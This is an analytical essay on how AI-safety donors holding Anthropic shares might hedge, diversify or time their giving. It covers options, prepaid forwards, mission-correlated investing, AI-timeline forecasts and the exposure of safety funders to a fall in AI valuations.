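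Listed options on Anthropic began trading on 23 November 2026, according to *Anthropic mit Optionsmarkt-Debüt* (2026), a German market report. At 60% volatility and a zero interest rate, a one-year put at the current price would cost about 24% of the share's value. Fully protecting $1 million of stock would cost about $240,000, and the donor would have to pay again the next year. A put with a floor 30% below the current price would cost about $83,000, but the donor would bear the first $300,000 of any loss. Buying a put on shares owned for a year or less also generally restarts the one-year holding period, which could reduce the deduction for a later gift.

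A collar avoids the upfront cost, because the donor pays for the put by selling a call with a higher strike price. *A Tax-Efficient Model Predictive Control Policy for Retirement Funding* (2025) describes this as self-financing when the two options cost the same. On a $100 share with 60% volatility, selling a call at about $166 would pay for a one-year put at $70. In practice, the call's strike price would probably be lower, because dealers tend to charge more for protection against large falls. A collar this wide should not count as a constructive sale. The US Treasury has never issued detailed rules on how narrow a collar can be, but tax advisers often want a gap between the strike prices of at least 15% to 20% of the share price.

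A variable prepaid forward also gives the donor cash. A bank pays now for shares the donor will deliver later, and the number of shares depends on the price at that time. For example, a bank might pay $850,000 for a three-year contract on 10,000 shares now worth $100 each, with a floor of $90 and a cap of $130.

| Share price after three years | Shares delivered to the bank | Value of the shares the donor keeps |
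|---|---|---|
| $60 | 10,000 | nothing |
| $120 | 7,500 | $300,000 |
| $200 | 8,000 | $400,000 |

The donor could give some of the $850,000 to a safety group straight away, but giving all of it would be rash, because they may owe about $200,000 in tax when they deliver the shares. Salinger (2026), in *Between 2 concentrated-stock strategies, a clear winner*, reported on academic research that found these contracts much more effective than a collar combined with a loan against the shares, though more complex and available to fewer people. The details of the arrangement can affect when the shares count as sold. In *Anschutz Company v. Commissioner* (2010), the Tax Court decided that a company owned by Philip Anschutz had sold its shares immediately, because it had also lent them to the bank.

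In an exchange fund, owners of different stocks pool their shares, and each gets a stake in the whole pool without making a taxable sale. In *Tech Millionaires Are Pooling Seven-Figure Nvidia and Apple Stakes Into Exchange Funds*, FitzGerald (2026) described a retired Apple engineer who could owe about $464,000 in federal tax on a gain of $1.95 million. She could defer the tax by joining such a fund, but would have to leave the money there for seven years. If most of the other members also bring technology stocks, she may still lose heavily in an AI slump. For shares already meant for charity, a donor-advised fund can diversify at once without paying the tax.

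A donor can also hedge by selling short the stock of a related company or an index. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, as Dina noted, but most of both companies' value comes from other businesses. If a stock has 60% volatility and a correlation of 0.5 with the hedge, even the best possible short position reduces the volatility only to 52%.

Hedging with an index short can also increase a donor's losses. Suppose a donor has $1 million of Anthropic stock and a $1 million short position in the Nasdaq index. If the index rises 3% in a day while Anthropic falls 2%, the donor loses $50,000. The broker can demand the $30,000 lost on the short position in cash, even if the donor still can't sell most of the Anthropic shares.

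## The case for holding AI shares because they may pay when safety money matters most

The calculations that favour selling early account for how much money a cause has, but not for how much it needs. If AI shares rise sharply because the technology is advancing faster than investors expected, safety work may become more urgent, and a donor who kept their shares will have more to spend on it. Keeping shares for this reason is a form of mission-correlated investing, which means choosing investments that tend to pay off when each dollar of grants does more good.

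### From tobacco shares to AI shares

*Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Brigitte Roth Tran, 2017) examines whether a foundation should own shares in a company whose activities it opposes. In the paper's model, a foundation that fights smoking invests its endowment, a shock changes both the amount of smoking and the price of tobacco shares, and the foundation then spends what it has. If smoking rises, tobacco shares rise too, so a foundation that owns them has more money to spend on the bigger problem. Roth Tran called this strategy mission hedging.

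This argument works only if an extra dollar does more good when the problem is bigger. One of Roth Tran's examples is an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit. If the fraction is 1%, the campaign helps 10,000 people when a country has a million smokers and 20,000 when it has two million. If it always helped 10,000 people, and each benefited equally, money would be no more useful in a bad year and the foundation would have no special reason to own tobacco shares.

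Hillebrandt (2018), in *A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’*, brought the idea to effective altruists, who look for the most cost-effective ways to do good. His main example was a climate foundation that buys fossil-fuel shares. Jonathan Harris later pointed out in *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* that money may instead do the most good when the world is already going well. For instance, a funder of work on space governance might have its best opportunities if SpaceX thrives. Owning SpaceX shares would then increase the good the funder does on average, but also widen the gap between good and bad outcomes. This is the opposite of a hedge, and Harris calls it mission leveraging.

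AI shares were an obvious candidate for this strategy. *Mission-correlated investing*, a wiki entry for effective altruists, notes that Open Philanthropy publicly mentioned considering such a portfolio. But Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that the idea was "a specific strategy for specific foundations". A university with broad aims has little reason to hedge against climate change, and a donor who might switch from AI safety to malaria has less reason to hold AI shares than one committed to AI safety.

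### Why covariance matters

Let *R* be what a dollar invested today grows to, and *V* the good that each dollar does when the donor spends it. The donor's result is *V × R*. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high at the same time, and is defined as the average of (*V* − average *V*) × (*R* − average *R*). Multiplying out the brackets gives the average of *V × R* minus the product of the two averages, so:

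*expected good = average V × average R + covariance of V and R*

Suppose a share now worth $1 will be worth $1.50 in a boom or $0.50 in a bust, with equal odds, while cash stays at $1. Both have the same average return. If a dollar does 2 units of good in the boom and 1 in the bust, the share does 3 units of good in the boom and 0.5 in the bust, an average of 1.75. Cash does 2 in the boom and 1 in the bust, an average of 1.5.

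| Good done by each dollar | Holding cash | Holding the share | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a boom, 1 in a bust | 1.5 | 1.75 | +0.25 |
| 1 in a boom, 2 in a bust | 1.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

So the same share can be a good or a bad investment for a charity depending on when its money does most good. *When to diversify?* (2022) expresses the difference as a yearly return, which makes it easier to compare with ordinary investment returns:

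*mission-correlated return = correlation × volatility of the investment × volatility of the good a dollar does*

The last volatility is measured as a percentage of the average. In the example, the correlation is 1 and the two volatilities are 50% and 33%, so the mission-correlated return is 17%. If money matters more in a boom, the share could lose 17% on average and still do as much good as cash. If money matters more in a bust, the share would have to gain 17% on average to match cash.

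### Is a safety dollar worth more in a boom?

In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022), Michael Dickens gives one reason why safety money may do more good if powerful AI is close. He compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn, where any idea might be the one that prevents a disaster. If powerful AI is decades away, somebody else will probably draw the same idea in time, but if it is close, the idea might never turn up without the donor's money. However, very fast progress could also leave too little time for any amount of research to succeed, in which case the extra money would do less good.

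Safety groups may also be able to buy more with their money in a boom. In the Forethought conversation *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), the researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that donors should do most of their spending when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, partly because AI workers could replace the human staff who are now hard to hire. A foundation could then direct thousands of AI workers to research biodefence or how AI models work.

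The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment on a reply to MacAskill, thinks this is badly wrong. He argues that by then either people will have lost control or safety will be going well and have plenty of funding, and that in both cases the best chances to influence events will have passed.

A dollar might instead do more good in a bust, because other funding would be scarce. In *Most donors get risk wrong*, Lewars (2026) argues that an AI crash would wipe out much of the funding for effective charities at once, and that "a philanthropic dollar will be worth the most at exactly that moment". A $300,000 grant might then keep together a research team that took five years to build, whereas in a boom it might fund a team's third-best project. However, a crash might also mean that AI is advancing more slowly, which would give the field longer to recover.

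Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, argues that waiting can reduce a donor's share of the funding, and assumes that impact depends on this share. A donor who gives $1 billion now might supply half of a year's funding. If they wait until their investments have grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other donors are preparing to give will have grown tenfold too, and the donor's $10 billion will be 1% of the total.

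The tenfold rise cancels out in this example. The donor's share of the funding falls from half to 1% because other people's money becomes available, which would happen even if AI shares stayed flat. So the example is mainly an argument for giving early. But Carol N's assumption is also a reason to sell the shares if the donor waits. Suppose other donors have 99 times as much money, all held in the share that ends at 1.5 or 0.5. If the donor holds the same share, they will supply 1% of the funding either way. If they hold cash, they will supply about 0.7% in the boom and 2% in the bust, an average of 1.3%.

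### Weighing urgency against other donors' wealth

These arguments conflict, but the covariance formula allows a rough comparison. Dickens mostly assumes that the value of a safety dollar rises in proportion to AI progress. He estimates the volatility of that progress at 4% to 20% a year, with an average of about 14%. He expects a simple basket of AI-related shares to correlate at about 0.2 with progress, and treats 0.5 as an upper bound. If Anthropic's stock has a 0.2 correlation with progress and 60% volatility, the average estimate gives a benefit of 0.2 × 60% × 14%, or 1.7 percentage points a year.

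The drawback, as with the small donor considered earlier, is that other safety donors grow richer at the same time. With risk aversion of 1 and 60% volatility, this is equivalent to losing 3.6 percentage points of return a year for every 10% of safety money already in Anthropic.

| Correlation with AI progress | Volatility of a safety dollar's value due to AI progress | Yearly benefit | Fraction of the pool in Anthropic that cancels it |
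|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% | 1.7 points | 5% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 6 points | 17% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 12 points | 33% |

The earlier estimate was that safety groups could expect about $5.9 billion of the founders' Anthropic stock. If so, the field would need roughly $30 billion of other money to bring that stock down to 17% of its funds. It probably doesn't have that much, so on Dickens's figures the risk of owning the same shares as other donors outweighs the benefit of having money when AI moves quickly.

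The bottom row shows what would change the answer. Dickens's data end in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and his volatility estimates rest partly on ordinary industries' revenues and on benchmarks from when AI systems were weaker. Someone who thinks a dollar spent on AI safety could easily become twice as valuable within two or three years would use a volatility figure well above 20%. That view isn't extreme in 2026, and it makes holding some AI shares look much more reasonable.

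*When to diversify?* suggests that a donor who cares only about AI risk might plausibly put 20% of their portfolio in AI stocks, but it mainly advises most donors to avoid whatever other donors in their movement already own.

### Whether the money arrives in time

A gain on paper doesn't help a safety group until someone sells the shares and makes a grant, and the group hires people. Suppose a breakthrough in February 2027 doubles Anthropic's share price and safety researchers expect dangerous systems by the end of the year. An employee who can sell in May might fund new staff by September. A co-founder whose lockup lasts until 19 November would have about six weeks left to do the same.

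Share prices can give donors some warning, because investors buy when they learn that profits are coming, before the profits arrive. Dickens still thinks hedging works only if transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) develops gradually. Prices would have to jump well before it arrived, while donors still had time to turn money into research.

Dickens also tried a model in which a donor's wealth grows until transformative AI appears, so fast progress leaves less time for the money to grow. He found no reasonable assumptions under which this model favoured hedging over ordinary investing. He thinks this may be the more accurate model, but says he made up both without a strong justification.

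MacAskill and Davidson respond to the timing problem by arguing that AI workers would let foundations expand much faster than they can today. But MacAskill worries that good philanthropy may depend on trying things in the real world and seeing what happens, which more AI labour can't speed up. For example, a policy group can use AI to draft a hundred bills overnight, but legislators may take years to trust the group.

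Donors can reduce the risk by funding a group's core staff now and holding shares only to fund its later expansion. The group would then have managers, accounts and a record of results when a boom came, and could use a large grant within months.

### One lab's stock or a basket

Even if money matters more when AI advances quickly, Anthropic's stock may not rise then. A rival could make the breakthrough. Cheap models that anyone can download could also become so good that no lab earns much profit, and the labs' shares would then fall despite AI's rapid progress.

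Roth Tran's model separates market-wide movements in a share's price from company-specific ones. A tobacco company is a good hedge because changes in smoking affect its shares more than they affect the market. Much of the company-specific movement in an AI lab's shares comes from competition with other labs, and a safety donor may care a great deal about which lab wins.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow and, if it is fast, Anthropic and a less careful rival are equally likely to lead. In the figures below, both investments have an average final value of 1.

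| Outcome | Chance | Anthropic stock | Basket of AI shares | Good per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, Anthropic leads | 25% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fast progress, the rival leads | 25% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Slow progress | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The basket produces 1.75 units of good on average. Anthropic's stock produces 1.5, no more than cash, because its largest gain comes when a careful company is already in the lead and money is less urgently needed. If a dollar did 2 units of good no matter which company led, the two investments would tie at 1.75, though the single stock would be riskier. Anthropic's stock would do more good than the basket only if Anthropic's lead made outside safety money more useful, perhaps because the company gave safety groups better access to its models.

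*Generalized 'mission hedging'*, another version of Hillebrandt's essay, adds the condition that a company should cause the harm, not just rise and fall in value with it. A lab meets this condition more clearly than a chipmaker or a cloud company. But a donor who buys a basket of several labs' main investors and suppliers doesn't have to guess which lab will win.

The historical evidence that a basket of shares tracks AI progress is weak. Dickens compared an index of semiconductor shares with three measures of progress, and used the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, as a check.

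| Measure of AI progress | Semiconductor shares | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, 2008–2021 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Computing power used in training, 2012–2021 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Model size, 2012–2021 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

On two of the three measures, the specialised index was hardly better than the broad one. But with only about a dozen yearly figures, a measured correlation of 0.2 could easily come from a true correlation of 0.5 or zero. AI also influenced share prices much less then than it does now. The results give good reason to doubt precise claims about hedging, but they are weak evidence of how AI shares would behave in 2027.

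Dickens's stronger objection to baskets was that a donor who can borrow has a better investment available. He assumed that a mixture of the world's shares and bonds returns 5% a year with 9% volatility, and that borrowing costs 2%. A donor who borrowed to hold 2.8 times their own money in that mixture would expect to earn about 10% a year with 25% volatility. He expected a basket of AI shares to return only 7% with the same volatility.

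Whether hedging can make up the difference depends on how volatile AI progress is. In Dickens's full model, which also allows for what the donor already owns, the basket beats the global mixture at a correlation of 0.25 if progress has 20% volatility, but needs a correlation of 0.5 if progress has 10% volatility. Dickens thought there was a 70% chance that safety donors should not shift more money into such hedges.

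Dickens made an exception for donors who can't borrow, a group that includes many small donors and charities. He concluded that they probably should hedge, because without borrowing the global mixture loses most of its advantage. But his model assumes that they sell the shares they started with and choose what to buy instead, so it supports exchanging one lab's stock for a basket rather than keeping it.

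Buying listed AI shares probably helps the companies grow only slightly, though some safety donors object to it for this reason. *When to diversify?* gives an estimate that each extra dollar invested in an average listed US company increases its size by about 3 cents, and by less for the largest companies. The effect on a donor's own judgement may be a bigger problem, because someone whose giving budget depends on AI profits has a reason to play down the dangers of AI or oppose rules that would reduce those profits.

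### Insiders who expect their shares to rise

Many employees hold their shares for the simpler reason that they think the shares are cheap. This belief affects the average return in the covariance formula and would matter just as much to a donor who supports malaria nets. *When to diversify?* and Dickens's work treat holding for this reason as an ordinary bet on profits rather than a form of mission-correlated investing.

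Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that many of Anthropic's staff seemed to consider its valuation too low. They acted on that view in April 2026, when investors offered to buy their shares. Lewars reported that the investors could not buy as many as they wanted because staff preferred to keep them. If the investors offered the same price as in February's funding round, the shares that staff kept had roughly tripled in value by 24 November.

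One success doesn't show that employees can pick the right time to hold. Shlomo Benartzi (2001), in *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock*, studied how US workers invested their retirement savings. Employees put about 40% of the contributions they controlled into company stock at the companies whose shares had done best over the previous ten years, and about 10% at the worst performers. These choices did not predict how the shares did afterwards, so the workers seem to have been following past returns rather than using inside knowledge. This mistake is most tempting after a very large rise, like the one Anthropic's staff have seen.

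Ilona Babenko and Rik Sen (2016), however, found in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?* that companies did better after their ordinary employees bought more stock through purchase plans. Staff at an AI lab may know more than most employees, because they use models that outsiders haven't seen. But part of their confidence is about AI in general, and the lab's shares are cheap only if AI advances faster than investors expect, the labs keep much of the profit, and this lab keeps its share of it. Anthropic's staff know much more about its next model than about what OpenAI or Google will release.

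MacAskill and Davidson think that investors who take transformative AI seriously could plausibly make 10 to 100 times their money. Anthropic was valued at $1.4 trillion in November, so a tenfold rise would make it worth $14 trillion and a hundredfold rise $140 trillion, which is more than the world now produces in a year. Returns at the top of that range would have to come from smaller companies, investing borrowed money, or an economy that had grown enormously.

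A modest advantage could still justify owning a broad basket of AI shares. In Dickens's model, a basket that beats the stock market by 1 percentage point a year is better than the global mixture bought with borrowed money, even with a correlation of 0.2 and 10% volatility in AI progress. Putting everything into one volatile stock requires a much higher expected return, about 36 percentage points a year above cash under the Merton rule with risk aversion of 1. An employee who expects AI to surprise the market, but can't say which lab will gain most, could give their Anthropic shares to a donor-advised fund and ask it to replace them with a technology index fund.

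## The case for giving now because time may be short

An Anthropic employee who is right that their shares will rise might still do more good by giving now. Much safety work helps only if it is finished before companies build the systems it is meant to make safe. If very capable AI arrives in 2028, a research team funded in 2027 may affect how companies build it, while a team that gets three times as much in 2029 may be too late to influence the important decisions.

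### The break-even test

A donor who waits gains if the shares rise but loses if each dollar does less good later. Waiting pays only if:

*share growth × later value of a dollar > 1*

A donor should wait if share growth multiplied by the later value of a dollar is more than 1, and give now if it is less. Share growth is the later price divided by today's price. The later value of a dollar is the good it will do then, as a fraction of the good it would do now. For example, if the shares double in a year and a later dollar does 40% as much good, the product is 0.8 and the donor should give now. At 60%, the product is 1.2 and the donor should wait.

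A donor who plans to wait may also never give. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". A 10% chance of never giving would cut the expected value of waiting from 60% to 54% of the value of giving now, and a doubling in the shares' value would only just justify the wait.

Other donors' money could reduce the value of giving later much more. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, wrote that grantmakers direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety and will soon direct more than $1 billion. If the total rose from $500 million to $1.5 billion while a donor waited, a later dollar would do a third as much good, assuming risk aversion of 1. The donor's shares would have to triple in value to make up for this. The drop would be smaller if the number of good projects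 grew too.

The expected increase in giving depends on the same companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving across all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI list. If OpenAI's listing is delayed again, safety money will stay scarce for longer, and a donor who held some money back could do more with it.

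### How soon AI might arrive

Forecasters disagree less than they used to. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Ege Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, unless development slows.

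The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, wrote in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers could arrive as soon as 2027. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued the same month that AI will affect society more slowly, because people and organisations take time to change. If these three are right, a policy group could still do useful work years after the technology arrives.

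The break-even test can use these forecasts. Suppose a research project takes two years and is useless if very capable AI arrives before it ends. A gift at the start of 2027 pays for results by 2029, and a gift a year later pays for results by 2030. The delay matters only if AI arrives during 2029, because otherwise either both projects finish in time or neither does. The table assumes a constant yearly risk.

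| Forecast | Arrival before 2029 | Arrival during 2029 | Share rise needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, at 50% | 50% | 14% | 39% |
| Erdil | 20% | 8% | 11% |

A donor who agrees with Erdil and expects a 15% return could reasonably wait. A donor who agrees with Kokotajlo would need a much higher return to justify waiting, but may well expect one, because AI shares could rise sharply if he is right.

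The shares' overall expected return can be misleading. If the shares rise tenfold when AI arrives and only 10% otherwise, a donor who thinks money will be useless after AI arrives should use the 10% figure when testing whether to give now, because the tenfold gain would come too late to help.

Very short timelines also weaken the case for giving to slow projects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that forecasts from several independent methods had moved earlier, but warned that on the shortest credible timelines many preparations may not be ready in time. A donor who expects superintelligence next year should look for work that can produce results in months, and might decide not to fund a new doctoral programme.

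### How quickly to spend

The test applies to each dollar separately. Since returns to grants diminish, a large donor should usually give some money now and keep the rest. Several researchers have tried to work out how much to give each year.

The economist Philip Trammell is best known for arguing for patient philanthropy. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) describes his models as assuming constant interest rates, diminishing returns and a low discount rate. The discount rate measures how much less a donor values good done a year later. A patient donor doesn't prefer the present for its own sake, and discounts mainly for the risk that a catastrophe makes later giving pointless.

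In the simplest version of this problem, a standard formula from economics gives the best spending rate:

*fraction to spend each year = return − (return − discount rate) ÷ risk aversion*

With risk aversion of 1, the donor should spend a fraction of their money each year equal to the discount rate, whatever the return. A higher return gives the donor more money later but makes each later dollar less useful, and the two effects cancel out. A donor who thinks money will be useless once very capable AI arrives can use the yearly chance of its arrival as the discount rate. Kokotajlo's forecast implies a yearly chance of about 33%, and Erdil's about 11%. The table assumes a steady return of 10%.

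| Discount rate | Risk aversion 0.5 | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | nothing yet | 2% | 6% |
| 11% (Erdil) | 12% | 11% | 11% |
| 33% (Kokotajlo) | 56% | 33% | 22% |

So under the same formula, a donor should be patient at a 2% risk but spend quickly at 33%. Trammell's reasoning doesn't settle whether AI safety donors should wait, because the answer depends mostly on the risk forecast.

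Cook and Corlouer built a more detailed model for AI safety. In it, one funder controls all the field's money and wants to maximise the chance of a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Each year the funder divides spending between research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a great deal, then little again. The model averages that chance over the possible arrival dates of AGI.

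Their main inputs were:

- $4 billion of starting money, growing by 20% a year at first and 8.5% eventually
- a 2% discount rate for other catastrophes
- a 23% increase in new research when a year's research spending doubles
- a half-life of 2.8 years for influence, because the AI companies that safety groups know may lose their lead

Because of the third input, spending everything at once is never optimal in the model. A fixed sum split evenly over two years produces about 62% more research than the same sum spent in one. The table gives the average yearly spending that Cook and Corlouer recommended for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital.

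| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

If safety is hard, the funder should save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, unless AGI is so close that there is no time to save. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the field was spending at most 3% a year. With medium difficulty and AGI arriving in 2030, the best schedule did 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year.

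The recommended spending rate rises with the discount rate and the amount of starting money. It falls if investments grow more slowly or if returns to spending diminish faster. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs at once, the best constant rate was only 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". It also gives little weight to research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness. More than half of their estimate of the wider movement's wealth was $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, which was lost within weeks when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The risk of such a loss is a reason to spend sooner.

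*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model and recommends much slower spending, about 3% a year if the median arrival date for AGI is 2050 and only 5% if AGI is expected within ten years. These rates are low partly because money left over after AGI arrives safely has value in the model. In an earlier version, where the only goal was to prevent extinction, the recommended spending was a much larger share of the money each decade, and sometimes all of it.

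*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) looks at AI developers and examines who should pay for the computing power used in safety research, and when. Its funding rule accounts for the services customers lose when research delays a new system. Donors don't bear that loss, so the rule doesn't apply directly to their giving.

If AI safety can expect about $5.9 billion of the Anthropic founders' stock, as assumed earlier, spending 8% a year would provide roughly $470 million and spending 35% would provide about $2.1 billion. The higher figure would probably exceed what all safety grantmakers now distribute.

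### Whether money will still matter after AI takes off

MacAskill and Davidson disagree that donors must spend before AGI arrives. They think investments could plausibly grow tenfold, in which case donors would do more good by waiting as long as a later dollar did more than 10% as much good as a dollar spent now. If investments grew a hundredfold, the threshold would be 1%.

Carol N reported that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N argued for 30% to 50% instead. MacAskill's figure works out to roughly 1.5% a year and Carol N's to roughly 10% to 18%, counting from August 2026, when Carol N was writing, and ignoring investment growth. Carol N's range is close to Cook and Corlouer's figures for a 2040 arrival but below their figures for a 2030 arrival.

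Much of the disagreement is about what money can buy at the last minute. Cook and Corlouer allowed for a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when funders know it is coming. They guessed that funders could spend only 10% of their money during a six-month alarm, partly because some of their assets would be hard to sell. They also guessed that doubling research spending then would produce only about 3.5% more research, because the few people able to help would probably work inside the AI companies. MacAskill and Davidson expect donors to be able to hire huge numbers of AI workers. Users of Cook and Corlouer's model can represent that view by raising the returns to late spending.

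The two sides also have different aims. In a comment on the same essay, Carol N explained that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are. Someone with that view may care more about trying to bring about the best future than about preventing extinction, and the best way to do that may become clear only once AI is advancing very quickly. A donor who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe has much less reason to wait.

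MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A single project can make good use of $200,000 but not of $10 billion, so a donor with $200,000 can give all of it to the best project they know. Giving now looks better for an ordinary engineer who believes in short timelines, unless they have unusually good reasons to expect their shares to rise a lot.

### Whether there are enough good grants this year

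Donors can't speed up safety work if they have nothing good to fund. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that it had searched for missed opportunities and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. He also said a shortage of grantmakers had limited its funding.

Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. For them to distribute $1 billion a year, each would have to grant $17 million to $33 million on average. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might therefore take years to reach anyone.

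This shortage can be a reason to give sooner. Grantmakers will probably be busier after spring 2027, when many more Anthropic employees can give away their shares. A donor who approaches them in January may get more attention than one who approaches them in June. Early money can also pay to train more grantmakers, which would make later gifts more useful.

Even if good technical projects are scarce, other kinds of work may be able to use money immediately. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argued that groups campaigning to slow AI down are badly underfunded and that more money would help within "weeks, not months". Gates used to campaign full-time, and most of the groups wrote their own descriptions for the post, so donors have reason to check its claims.

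Waiting also lets donors learn which approaches work. Research on today's models could become obsolete, and Cook guessed that only 1% to 30% of it would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. Influence fades faster, and his half-life estimate implies that a policy group would keep about 61% of its influence after two years. These losses matter much more to a donor who expects AGI in 2050 than to one who expects it in 2028.

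Carol N replied that donors learn partly by making grants and checking the results, so a donor who waits to learn may learn little. New organisations also need time to find out what they are good at and to earn people's trust. A team that receives $500,000 in 2027 might be ready to use $5 million in 2028. Without the first grant, the donor might not find a good use for the $5 million.

Even MacAskill thinks spending to prepare for faster giving later will often be the best use of money now. He treats such spending as separate from ordinary grants, but Carol N thinks the two largely overlap. Carol N's view seems more accurate for young organisations, since an ordinary research grant also helps them grow. The overlap is smaller for a grant that buys a year of computing time.

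### Giving while the shares are locked

Anthropic staff whose shares are still locked can give cash from their salaries, savings or earlier share sales. An engineer could give $100,000 of savings in December and replace it by selling shares in May. If the shares cost nothing and the tax on the gain is 23.8%, the engineer would need to sell about $131,000 worth.

The engineer could instead have given those shares to charity in May, so giving five months earlier costs the charity $31,000. Leaving aside tax deductions and any change in the share price, the early gift is better if a dollar in May does less than 76% as much good as a dollar in December.

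The company match can make it better to wait until May. If Anthropic added three shares for every one donated, the charity would receive about $525,000 in May, and the early gift would be better only if a later dollar did less than 19% as much good. With a one-for-one match, the threshold would be 38%. But someone who owns more shares than the match covers can give early from savings, sell the unmatched shares to replace that money, and still donate the matched shares in May.

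Before the lockup ends, staff with no spare cash can choose which groups to support and tell them how much to expect. A signed pledge may let a group with healthy reserves start hiring, or persuade another funder to cover its costs until the money arrives. Employees can also give time before they can sell any shares. A researcher at an AI company could help a grantmaker judge technical proposals this winter, which would ease the shortage Favaloro described.

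## How far a fall in AI valuations would cut safety budgets

The cases for selling shares early, holding them and giving now all depend on how much money other donors would have left after an AI slump. A donor can keep their shares without much worry if safety budgets would shrink by a tenth, but money held outside AI becomes far more valuable if they would shrink by half. Nobody has measured the exposure properly, but public data give a rough range.

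### From share prices to grants

The size of the cut depends on who supplies the money and how each of them reacts to a fall in AI share prices:

*cut in safety funding = sum of (each funder's share of the total × its sensitivity × market fall)*

A funder's sensitivity is the percentage by which it cuts its grants for each 1% fall in AI shares. Suppose AI shares fall by 40% and the field has three sources of money.

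| Source | Share of the total | Sensitivity | Cut in its own grants | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors with Anthropic stock | 50% | 1.5 | 60% | 30 points |
| A foundation with a fund of AI shares | 30% | 1 | 40% | 12 points |
| A government agency | 20% | 0 | none | none |

Safety funding falls by 42%, slightly more than the market, even though a fifth of the money was completely safe.

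How much a fall in AI valuations affects a funder depends partly on how far its own assets fall. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic's stock fell 9.1% while the Nasdaq index fell 5.3% (Troise and Veiga, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, 2026). The stock fell about 1.7 times as much as the index, although the two moved in opposite directions on the next trading day.

The size of the cut also depends on how much of the loss the funder passes on. If a donor gives away 5% of their wealth each year, their giving falls by the same percentage as their wealth. A donor who gives a fixed $10 million a year cuts nothing until the money runs short.

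The formula stops working in a very large crash, because a funder can't cut more than its whole budget. A funder with a sensitivity of 1.5 stops giving once the market has fallen by two thirds.

### Who supplies the money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 private funders and how much each expects to give in 2026, about $1.85 billion in total. Manifund is itself a small funder that runs an online platform for charitable projects.

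Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, Macroscopic is a Swiss grantmaker, and the Astralis Foundation pools money from donors in several countries. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightcone Commons run grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others.

In the table, the giving figures come from Manifund. The sensitivities are guesses based on what is known about each funder's money.

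| Source | Expected giving in 2026 | Share | Where the money comes from | Guessed sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion (announced) | 54% | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune | 0.5 to 1 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million (estimate) | 13% | OpenAI shares | 0 to 1 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million (target, since taken down) | 11% | Wealthy donors, assets unknown | 0.5 to 1.5 |
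| SFF and Lightcone Commons | $109 million (partly a forecast) | 6% | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Macroscopic | $100 million (announced maximum) | 5% | Assets unknown | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million (target) | 5% | More than a dozen donors | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Six smaller funders | $93 million (mostly estimates) | 5% | Mixed | 0.3 to 1 |
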